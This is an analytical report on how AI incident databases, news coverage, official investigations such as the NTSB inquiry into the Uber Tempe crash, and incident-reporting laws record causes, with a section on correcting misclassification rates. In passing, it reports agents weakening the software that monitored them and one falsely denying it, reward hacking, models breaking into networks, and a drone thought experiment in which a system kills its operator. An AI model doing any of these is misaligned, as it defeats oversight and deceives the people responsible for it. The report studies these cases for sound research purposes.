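Richards and colleagues warn that the database's sample is far from representative. Journalists prefer events that are surprising or controversial, only a small fraction of what they publish reaches the database, and nearly all of that is in English. A handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports, and the most prolific are current or former editors of the database. One of them told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.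 The number of reports per incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, therefore depends partly on when that person stopped looking. Seven incidents concern ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and the researchers think the prominence of policing may reflect the interests of a small team of editors.

Well-known companies also appear often. Large technology firms built or deployed the system in 35 per cent of incidents, and one group of incidents contains 41 Tesla crashes.

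News selection affects the mix of causes in the database as well as the number of incidents. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to under-represent harms "unfolding as ordinary administration", which is how benefits formulas usually cause harm. Arkansas's home-care formula became news because lawyers sued. Pooling adds some fixed rules to the count of AI failures, but news selection probably keeps many others out. Trained models used quietly inside private companies are missing too, so nobody can tell whether fixed rules make up a larger or smaller share of the database than of real harm.

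Companies could fill some of the gaps by explaining what went wrong, and since 2023 the AIID's editors have tried to tag official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports with this tag, which were attached to 48 incidents, and found that only five met the database's own definition of a response. The other 97 per cent were mistagged, though these errors concern who was speaking rather than what caused the harm.

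Many of the mislabelled reports recorded reactions from victims, parents or politicians. One incident with 21 "responses" concerned fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school. Some students and staff said they had seen the images in private chats, but the police had not recovered any, so even the claim that AI was involved relied on witnesses' accounts.

Other reports quoted a company's response to a journalist, in which the company often blamed somebody else. After a sepsis-detection algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. If that is true, part of the cause lies in the hospital's settings rather than the model, but a reader of the article can't check.

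The five genuine responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay and a report on a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies promised to learn and improve but "communicated nothing about what was being learnt". Earlier work, including *Why We Need to Know More* (2022), which compared the data fields of several incident collections, had criticised press reports for lacking technical detail. Richards and colleagues, whose study of these reports is the largest, accept this criticism. They seem right to argue that the AIID is better suited to studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react than to finding technical causes.

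### Three ways of counting

The AI Incident Database asks the public to submit doubtful events, and its editors decide whether they count as incidents. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports, a figure that is easy to mistake for the number of incidents. In a talk, McGregor explained that the founders chose the word "incident" over "accidents, failures, malfunctions" because those terms do not cover intentional harm. A journalist who changes "AI incidents" to "AI failures" is therefore using a term the founders deliberately rejected. McGregor now advises people to name the type of incident, such as security, safety or misuse.

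The second collection, AIAAIC, is broader still. Its name stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", and it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. AIAAIC describes its entries as "driven by and relating to" AI, algorithms and automation. A written formula therefore qualifies whether or not it counts as AI, and a controversy can qualify even if nobody was harmed. The only total in its published descriptions is "1,000+", in an undated passage quoted by beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*.

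AIAAIC openly covers algorithmic and automation incidents as well as AI ones, but people who reuse its data tend to call them all AI incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), for example, builds its taxonomy of "AI privacy and ethical incidents" from AIAAIC entries. Any such study has to screen out incidents involving plain algorithms and automation first, or it will count them as AI incidents alongside those involving trained models.

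The third method is automated. The OECD's monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. The OECD describes what follows:

1. The monitor retrieves events tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (plausible future harm) and unrelated events.
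3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides. An event with one "incident" article and two "hazard" articles becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software compares the summary with existing entries and merges those that seem to describe the same event.

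None of these steps establishes what failed. The vote in the third step can outweigh one mistaken article, but news outlets often copy one another, so five articles that attribute a failure to AI may all depend on one reporter's guess. Mylius found that commentary in news reports caused errors in a similar classifier, and the OECD's models may make similar errors because they also process the articles.

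The monitor also handles late reports poorly. It collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that any published later will probably be misclassified as a separate event. But reliable information about causes tends to arrive late. OpenAI, for example, took five days to admit that its own models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion. A late correction may therefore be counted as a second incident, while the first record stays uncorrected.

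The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026. Among 17 of its newest entries, all dated December 1, the monitor labelled 11 as incidents and six as hazards. The hazards included a forecast that advanced AI could wipe out asset values and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. In most of the incidents, people had used AI for something harmful, such as faking a photograph of two actors or breaking into a government network. One incident concerned a state trooper who allegedly used a licence-plate reader to track her ex-husband's car.

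Two of the 17 entries overlook a cause that appears in their own text. South Korea's justice ministry had published parole records with personal details masked, and according to the monitor's summary, people uncovered the details with "AI tools and simple copy-paste methods". The title and the generated explanation of why this was an AI incident mention only the AI tools. If copying and pasting was enough to reveal the hidden text, the main fault was the ministry's poor masking, and the case might well fail the AIID's but-for test.

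In the other entry, the monitor combined two unrelated events. In Britain, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network during a test with safeguards disabled. In Canada, real attackers used AI tools to breach government systems. The monitor's explanation treats the simulated break-in as "realized harm from AI use". The monitor also gave the Canadian breach a separate entry on the same day, so it counted that breach twice.

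Seventeen entries from one day are too few to yield an error rate, and none of the three projects appears to have published one.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Editors review public submissions | Independent group collects entries | Language models classify news articles |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Incidents and controversies relating to AI, algorithms or automation | Actual or plausible harm from the development, use or malfunction of AI |
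| Latest total | 6,173 reports (May 2026) | "1,000+" entries (undated) | About 19,533 incidents and hazards (December 2026) |
| Published error rate | None known | None known | None known |

The totals measure different things, so the OECD's larger figure does not show that the AIID has missed two-thirds of all incidents. The OECD's figures for its own output are also inconsistent, with one page giving an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in a table and 30 a day in the note beneath it. The OECD says it does not independently verify what the articles report.

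### How the totals become "AI incidents"

Most people see these numbers in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2023 edition used AIAAIC's count and reported that incidents and controversies had increased 26-fold since 2012. The 2024 edition switched to the AIID and gave 123 incidents for 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave 233 for 2024 and called this an increase of 56.4 per cent. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 362 for 2025, 55 per cent more than for 2024.

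An increase of 56.4 per cent to 233 implies about 149 incidents in 2023, not the 123 first published. The AIID's editors evidently kept adding incidents from 2023 after the earlier edition came out. Measured from the original 123, the increase is 89 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but late additions alone made this large difference, which is a good reason not to read much into one year's growth rate.

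The wording changes as well as the numbers. Our World in Data, a widely used statistics site, republishes the series, and Our World in Data (2026) describes it as incidents in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm". This description drops the AIID's "alleged" and replaces "implicated" with "caused", though the AIID's own early definition also referred to systems that caused harm. The previous year's chart uses AIID data, but its title, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (Our World in Data, 2025), fits AIAAIC better. The title is probably left over from the years when the AI Index used AIAAIC.

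News outlets then report the totals. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and noted that reports of AI incidents had risen by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. But 2022 is a poor starting point. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) found that the AIID took in fewer reports that year because of a limitation in data collection, not because there were fewer incidents. Unless editors have since added the missing reports, some of the later rise comes from more complete data collection.

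The OECD's monthly incident count has also risen, reaching 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. However, the OECD monitor's front page shows that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. A count taken from the news will usually grow when journalists write more about a subject, even if nothing else changes.

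In their guide to the AI Incident Database (AIID), Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the archive is weakest when they treat it as a complete census. AIID staff have also called it "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world", in an essay on its achievements. The guide's description is better, because a measure of AI harms would need a known relationship between the harms that happen and those that get recorded, and nobody has established one.

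### What studies of the coverage have measured

Very little research has examined how often journalists call a fixed rule "AI" or blame a model for a person's mistake. Chen and colleagues wrote that the way journalism reports AI incidents had received little analytical attention. Their study used software to group the AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018, broader social effects such as predictive policing by 2019, and ChatGPT and other generative AI from 2023. Because the groups are based on subject, an article about predictive policing belongs in the same group whether the police used a trained model or a points table.

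Larger projects have also studied what the media cover rather than what caused the incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports from its incident monitor into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks differs between countries and political leanings. It reasonably argues that news can help to map risks in their social setting, but a map of which risks worry people in each country cannot show whether reporters correctly identified the causes of incidents.

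To measure that, researchers would have to record the cause reported in each article and the source of that explanation. They should give a company's admission more weight than an outside expert's guess, and give no weight to a headline that mentions "AI" when the article's text does not.

The evidence so far consists of anecdotes. In November 2026, Microsoft had a major outage, a riverboat crashed in New Orleans, and US authorities halted flights across the country. *Blame It On the Robots* (Archer, 2026) describes social media posts that linked all three to AI. Archer thought ordinary human error was more likely, but admitted he could not follow Microsoft's explanation of its outage. The people posting had no evidence that AI was the cause, and Archer had not established the causes either.

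### A thought experiment that became a drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. He said the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes ordered it to hold fire, so it killed the operator. When its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary, and within days newspapers around the world had reported the story.

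The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. So no model had done anything, whereas the fuller account of Tay changed only the explanation for some posts.

The scenario is still a clear illustration of reward hacking, and Hamilton maintained that it was plausible. It can help explain a threat model, but it isn't evidence that the threat has occurred. The corrected story might still add to an incident total, depending on the database. The AIID's rules exclude thought experiments by default, but the OECD's monitor also counts hazards. It accepted a forecast about asset prices as a hazard, so it might accept the drone scenario too.

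### The AIID's safeguards and its older records

The exclusion of thought experiments is one of several rules in Atherton and McGregor's guide that would keep out misleading stories. Editors should normally leave out a story in which AI is only a "rhetorical label", the destination for money or data, or a company's line of business. They should also leave out model errors that stay inside testing, a rule that would probably have excluded the simulated break-in in Britain. One example on the site of a headline that does not qualify is a report that small changes to street signs can fool machine learning, which the AI Incident Database rejects because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Editors can keep such reports separately as "issues".

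Under the guide, editors match the wording of qualifying stories to the evidence. They write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit, and keep that wording after a settlement in which nobody admits fault. If a regulator or court formally finds a violation, they state the finding directly. If experts dispute whether a video is AI-generated, editors must attribute the claim to someone in the title. These rules help records describe doubt more honestly, but the annual total doesn't reflect that doubt, because an incident that "allegedly" involved a biased model counts the same as a proven one.

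The guide also says that editors should revise a record if later articles undermine a central claim. If they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may have to reclassify or remove the record. The rule is sound, but it works only if an editor sees the correction. When sources are about equally good, the guide advises basing a new record on the earliest free article. Early articles are the most likely to have the cause wrong, though editors can add better reports later. *Lessons for Editors* conceded that the core editing method did not explicitly address uncertainty about facts such as causation.

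Editors mostly leave older records as they are unless they happen to be revising them. Atherton and McGregor want any wider cleanup to be a planned project with a defined scope and a record of every change. Their priority list for old records covers removing uninformative "unknown" tags, merging duplicate names, and moving products out of fields meant for companies. A separate list for audits includes overconfident titles. Neither list includes rechecking whether the system in an old record was AI, or whether it caused the harm.

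That choice is defensible for a small team, because researching old incidents takes time and researchers could not reproduce earlier results if editors quietly rewrote records. But the annual series therefore combines events admitted under different rules. The early records include the trading algorithm in the 2010 flash crash, while a story submitted today has to pass the but-for test and the list of exclusions. If the newer rules are stricter in practice, the series understates growth, because the early years include events that editors would now reject. Late additions to past years also change the series, and merging two names for one company can change that company's count. For these reasons, Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they downloaded the data.

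## What official investigations and required reports record about cause

Reporters and database editors usually depend on what companies, police and witnesses tell them. Official investigators can also obtain a machine's records, which sometimes contradict all three. That happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash for 20 months.

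### The early headlines about Tempe

News reports differed on the cause from the first day. Levin and Carrie (2018) attributed the death to the car in their headline, *Self-Driving Uber Kills Arizona Woman In First Fatal Crash Involving Pedestrian*. *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018) quoted the local police chief, who thought the video shifted the blame towards Herzberg because she "came from the shadows right into the roadway". Attention then moved to Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat. Blaming her was the leading media narrative up to May, according to The Outline's *Uber self-driving car that struck woman may have guessed (wrongly) she wasn't*.

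According to *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona* (Meyer, 2018), Uber executives told a news site in May that the software had detected Herzberg but was set to dismiss objects in its path too readily. Within about seven weeks, the press had blamed the car, the victim, the operator and the software's settings. Anyone classifying the incident from press reports could have found support for any of these causes.

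The NTSB tries to stop the companies involved from announcing causes early. Meyer describes a case in which a Tesla driver died near San Francisco within days of the Tempe crash. The NTSB had warned Tesla not to comment on the cause, but Tesla publicly blamed the driver, and the agency removed the company from the investigation.

### What the car's log showed

Uber supplied the car's data, and investigators checked the movements it recorded against separate recordings from Volvo, which built the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contradicts the police account in several places. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Herzberg, on a road with a 45 mph limit. Police had said it was doing 38 mph in a 35 mph zone. Investigators who visited at the same time of night could also see much better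 than the video suggested.

The log recorded what the software took Herzberg to be and where it expected her to go.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
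| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian, but the changes in her label caused harm mainly because of a rule written into the software. It used an object's label and previous positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever her label changed, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. As a result, the software never predicted that she would cross in front of the car, even though the sensors detected her for more than four seconds as she walked steadily across the road.

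A second set of rules applied once the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. To prevent false alarms from making the car brake violently, Uber had programmed the software to delay braking for one second, without alerting the operator, if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. If braking at Uber's limit could still prevent the collision after that second, the car would brake that hard. Otherwise the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

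The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and because the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands when the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

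Uber's executives were therefore only partly right in May. Concern about false alarms did explain the one-second delay, but the software tracked Herzberg until the impact and did not dismiss her as a false alarm. Hoffmann and Frase's account is also incomplete. They describe a model that was poor at classifying jaywalkers and recognised her too late, but they leave out the rules under which the software discarded her earlier positions and delayed braking.

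Even this log is not enough to fully separate learned behaviour from fixed rules. The unstable labels probably came from a trained classifier, but the NTSB doesn't specify which parts of the perception software Uber had trained. The agency also explains the missing "pedestrian" label in two ways. In one passage, it attributes the missing label to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross away from a crosswalk, which would explain the wrong predicted path but not the wrong label.

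Uber later replayed the crash with software from September 2018. The newer version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed how the software tracked objects, how it treated jaywalkers and when it braked, so we can't tell which change prevented the collision in the replay. Uber could have applied the but-for test to each part by replaying the crash with one change at a time.

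### How the NTSB ordered the causes

Records also contradicted the operator, Vasquez, who told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet had recorded no activity, and her phone records showed that she had been streaming a video for the whole trip. The camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

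The NTSB's formal finding of probable cause lists Vasquez first, for failing to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It then lists three contributing failures by Uber, which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other contributing factors are Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

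The NTSB left the software's failure to recognise her out of that statement and listed it among the 19 separate findings, as a limitation whose risks Uber did not manage. It reasoned that a system still in development will make mistakes, so safety depends on its developers' precautions for catching them. That is a good reason to fault Uber's precautions, but it doesn't show that the software contributed less to the death than the operator did.

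Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, criticises the NTSB for leaving the driving system out of the contributing factors. It rightly calls the one-second delay "a feature, not a bug", meaning that the software's designers intended it. But it also says that the software finally identified Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact, whereas the log shows that it identified a bicycle on a collision course.

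The order of the findings is also awkward because the NTSB itself concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her performance. About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, and supervisors rarely watched the recordings that would have shown her using a phone. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits this case, because Vasquez had enough control to put the phone away, and the NTSB called her longest glance down a clear example of deliberate distraction.

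Someone coding only the statement of probable cause would record human error and poor management. Coding the findings as well would add a perception failure, and coding the log would add several fixed rules. The statement, findings and log all come from the same report, so a database that cites an official investigation should record which part it used.

The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability in its probable-cause statement, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors separately charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

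### The US crash-reporting order

No agency could spend 20 months investigating every crash, so for most crashes involving automation, researchers rely on reports that manufacturers must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA first ordered these reports in 2021. The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on June 16, and requires reports for three years from the date it was issued. NHTSA has also planned a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*.

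The order separates automated driving systems from Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system can do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Prototypes count even with a safety operator on board, so Uber's test car would have been in this category. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to stay alert throughout.

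For both kinds of system, companies must report a serious crash within five days if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A crash is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the order also covers crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed. It covers many minor crashes too, which companies report monthly. Failing to report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

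These conditions establish that automation was present, not that it caused the crash. A system counts as "engaged" even if the driver tried to turn it on and it didn't turn on. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. The software could still have contributed to those 33, because a car that brakes unexpectedly can cause another to run into it, but it would be wrong to count all 37 as failures of automated driving.

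Companies have also misclassified their own systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse. NHTSA has been working with them to correct the records. If the companies that made or operated the systems made these mistakes, outside annotators relying on news articles are unlikely to do better.

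The public may not see the most useful information about cause. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA may reject the request. Companies must report allegations even if they have not verified them. They must update reports of serious cases if they learn something materially new, but they don't have to look for more details.

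Readers cannot use the totals to rank manufacturers, for reasons NHTSA explains. Some cars send detailed data to the manufacturer immediately after a crash, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

Suppose manufacturer A reports 100 crashes over 200 million miles driven with the system on, and manufacturer B reports 20 over 20 million. The reported rates are 0.5 crashes per million miles for A and 1 for B, so B has the higher rate despite reporting fewer crashes. If A learns of every crash but B learns of only one in four, B actually had 80 crashes, or 4 per million miles, which is eight times A's rate.

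Even if NHTSA collected the mileage, the rates wouldn't be fully comparable. Driver assistance used mainly on motorways faces different hazards from a driverless taxi in a city centre, and the reporting thresholds for the two technologies differ. The thresholds also changed in 2025, when NHTSA added a damage threshold for minor crashes involving automated driving systems, so a fall in reports since then might not be due to safer software.

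### What newer rules ask about cause

None of the main AI laws explicitly requires incident reports to include whether the part that failed was a rule, a person or a trained model.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that would help investigators tell whether a written rule or learned behaviour caused the incident, but the provider doesn't have to report which.

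The European Commission's draft guidance, published in September 2025, interprets indirect causes broadly. If a doctor chooses the wrong treatment because software misread a scan, the harm can count as a serious incident even though a person made the final decision. This should keep providers from using the doctor's decision to hide a model's error, but the count of serious incidents will also include many that involved human decisions. Simple formulas like the one in Arkansas should mostly not appear in these reports, since the Commission excludes fixed human-written rules from its definition of AI. The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so there may not be many reports to study for some time.

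The EU asks for more information about the most capable general-purpose models. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) reports that a draft code of practice would have had developers report the root causes of serious incidents. The final code, published in July 2025, kept a root-cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and what contributed to them. This comes closest to the missing question, although the code is voluntary and has no separate category for written rules.

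California's SB 53 requires much less. A developer must give the date of a critical safety incident, explain why it qualifies as one, describe it briefly in plain language, and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The reason it qualifies may reveal the type of cause. If an incident qualifies because a model deceived its developer, for example, the cause must be at least partly learned behaviour. But if it qualifies because someone died, the developer can meet the requirement without explaining which part of the system failed. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers will have to rely on anonymised annual summaries.

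New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, requires a similarly brief account but allows only 72 hours. A short deadline helps officials respond to an emergency but makes a reliable explanation less likely. OpenAI, for example, took over a month to settle on its explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The OECD's common reporting framework of 2025 is a voluntary template for governments and other organisations. Its 29 criteria include information about a system's data and model, so a reporter can describe a technical fault. But a country can adopt the framework without requiring companies to identify what failed.

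| | Time limit | What it asks about cause | Must the report name a rule, a person or a trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most widespread incidents | A proven or likely link between system and harm | No |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Why the incident qualifies, with a short description | No |
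| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same as California | No |
| OECD framework | None | Details of the data and model, if the adopter wants them | No |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a 2023 Chinese regulation that requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. Those reports concern what a system produced, but the same illegal sentence could result from the model's training or from a user telling the system to repeat it.

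### OpenAI's published cases

Developers can disclose more than the law requires. Fortune reported that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI decided which cases to publish and how to categorise them. Its categories, such as reward hacking and persisting with impossible tasks, describe learned behaviour more precisely than any of the laws above. But these categories, like the machine-learning labels in the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, can draw attention away from other causes, such as a badly written permission or a careless supervisor.

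OpenAI has also admitted when it could not explain a case. On October 20 it described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. Anyone entering these cases in a database should record the cause as "unknown" instead of choosing the nearest category.

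The admission also shows a limit of logs. In Tempe, investigators used the log and Uber's description of its rules to explain why the car failed to predict Herzberg's path. OpenAI, by contrast, can study its agents' actions and still not know why training led a model to act that way. Finding out may take experiments such as the ablation that METR has called for.

Neither the 19 cases nor NHTSA's totals can reliably be used to rank the companies involved, whether developers or carmakers. A competitor that publishes no such cases could have safer agents, poorer monitoring or a more cautious legal department.

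### Proposals for logs and system details

Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard format for reporting attacks on AI systems, based partly on interviews with experts. Each report would describe the system, the incident and the consequences in enough detail for others to act on and, in some cases, to reproduce the incident. The proposal covers only security, but the same details would help with accidents. A description of the system's parts would show whether it contained a trained model, though not necessarily whether the model caused the failure.

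Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that the details that determine how vulnerable a model is include its architecture and weights, which may be valuable business assets. Of the nine incident collections they compared in June 2024, only three took direct submissions. One of those, Huntr, had more than 1,000 entries, but they concerned the security of ordinary software. Another of the three had four entries.

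People who report incidents may also fear punishment. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable. People who might otherwise volunteer an embarrassing detail will keep quiet if the agency receiving it can fine them. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for sharing lessons and another in which complaints from the public can lead to audits.

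They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because no single group sees everything. US aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different staff, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. One study they cite estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI incidents, partly because a biased decision leaves less clear evidence than a collision with a bird.

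Reporting more detail also takes more work. NHTSA cut its reporting requirements in 2025, and its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the aim was to let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Some of the old requirements do seem unnecessary, since companies had to file a report every month even if they had nothing to disclose. A question about cause would be more useful than those empty reports, but answering it properly might take an engineer weeks.

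When logging is voluntary, a company that records more will find more incidents and may look less safe. Requiring every company to keep the same basic logs would reduce this disadvantage. The logs need not all be public. For example, the NTSB published the labels that Uber's software gave Herzberg and the rules that delayed braking, so readers can follow what went wrong without seeing the source code.

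A regulator could keep most of the evidence confidential and still publish whether the cause was a fixed rule, learned behaviour, a person, several of these, or unknown, along with the evidence for that answer. Companies afraid of lawsuits might choose "unknown" too often. Inspectors could check a random sample of answers against the logs, which would discourage this and show how often the published causes were wrong.

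## How wrong labels change risk estimates, threat models and priorities

Once inspectors know how often the labels are wrong, they can use simple arithmetic to calculate how those errors change a count. Epidemiologists worked out the method decades ago for medical tests, which also miss real cases and raise false alarms. Nobody appears to have measured these error rates for an AI incident database, so the worked examples use illustrative figures.

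### How labels can nearly double a risk

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate p, the true share of recorded incidents that came from learned behaviour. Coders label these incidents "model failure", but they miss some and wrongly label others that had different causes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of incidents from learned behaviour that get the label, and specificity (Sp) is the share of all other incidents that don't.

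Two groups of incidents end up with the label. One is the true cases that coders recognised, which make up Se × p of the database. The other is the fixed rules and human errors that coders mistook for model failures, which make up (1 − Sp) × (1 − p). The observed share, q, is their sum:

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Suppose learned behaviour caused 300 of 1,000 incidents, so its true share is p = 0.30. Coders correctly label 95 per cent of these (Se = 0.95), or 285 incidents. They correctly leave the label off only 60 per cent of the other 700 (Sp = 0.60), so they mislabel 280. In total, they attribute 565 incidents to learned behaviour, which gives a measured share of q = 0.565. An analyst using these labels would report that learned behaviour caused most of the incidents, when it caused fewer than a third.

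Such lopsided errors are plausible because a reporter who calls all software "AI" will rarely miss a trained model but will often give a formula the same label. Most incidents in the example are not true cases, so even a moderate error rate among them produces nearly as many wrong labels as right ones.

### Correcting the count

Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the calculation backwards. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the same equation for p:

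p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.565 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.165 ÷ 0.55 = 0.30, the true share.

The denominator measures how much better the coders do than chance. If they gave the label to 95 per cent of true cases and also to 95 per cent of everything else, the denominator would be zero and the labels would contain no information about p. When the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this problem when language models do the labelling.

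A corrected estimate can be very uncertain even when error rates are low. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to an HIV survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 per cent, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The test's specificity was estimated from a study with only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom had tested positive. If two of them had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero.

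For AI incidents, the equivalent of that study would be a checked sample, in which investigators use logs, code or court documents to establish what failed. Suppose they draw 200 incidents at random from the 1,000 and find that 60 are cases of learned behaviour. If the analyst uses the error rates from those 200 to correct the labels on the whole database, the estimate is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The checked sample alone gives the same estimate with a margin of about six points. With labels this poor, the analyst would do better to ignore them and report the result from the checked sample.

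*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes PPI++, a method that combines the two. It starts from the true share in the checked sample, then adjusts it if the label is more or less common in the full database than in the sample. It gives the adjustment less weight when the labels are unreliable.

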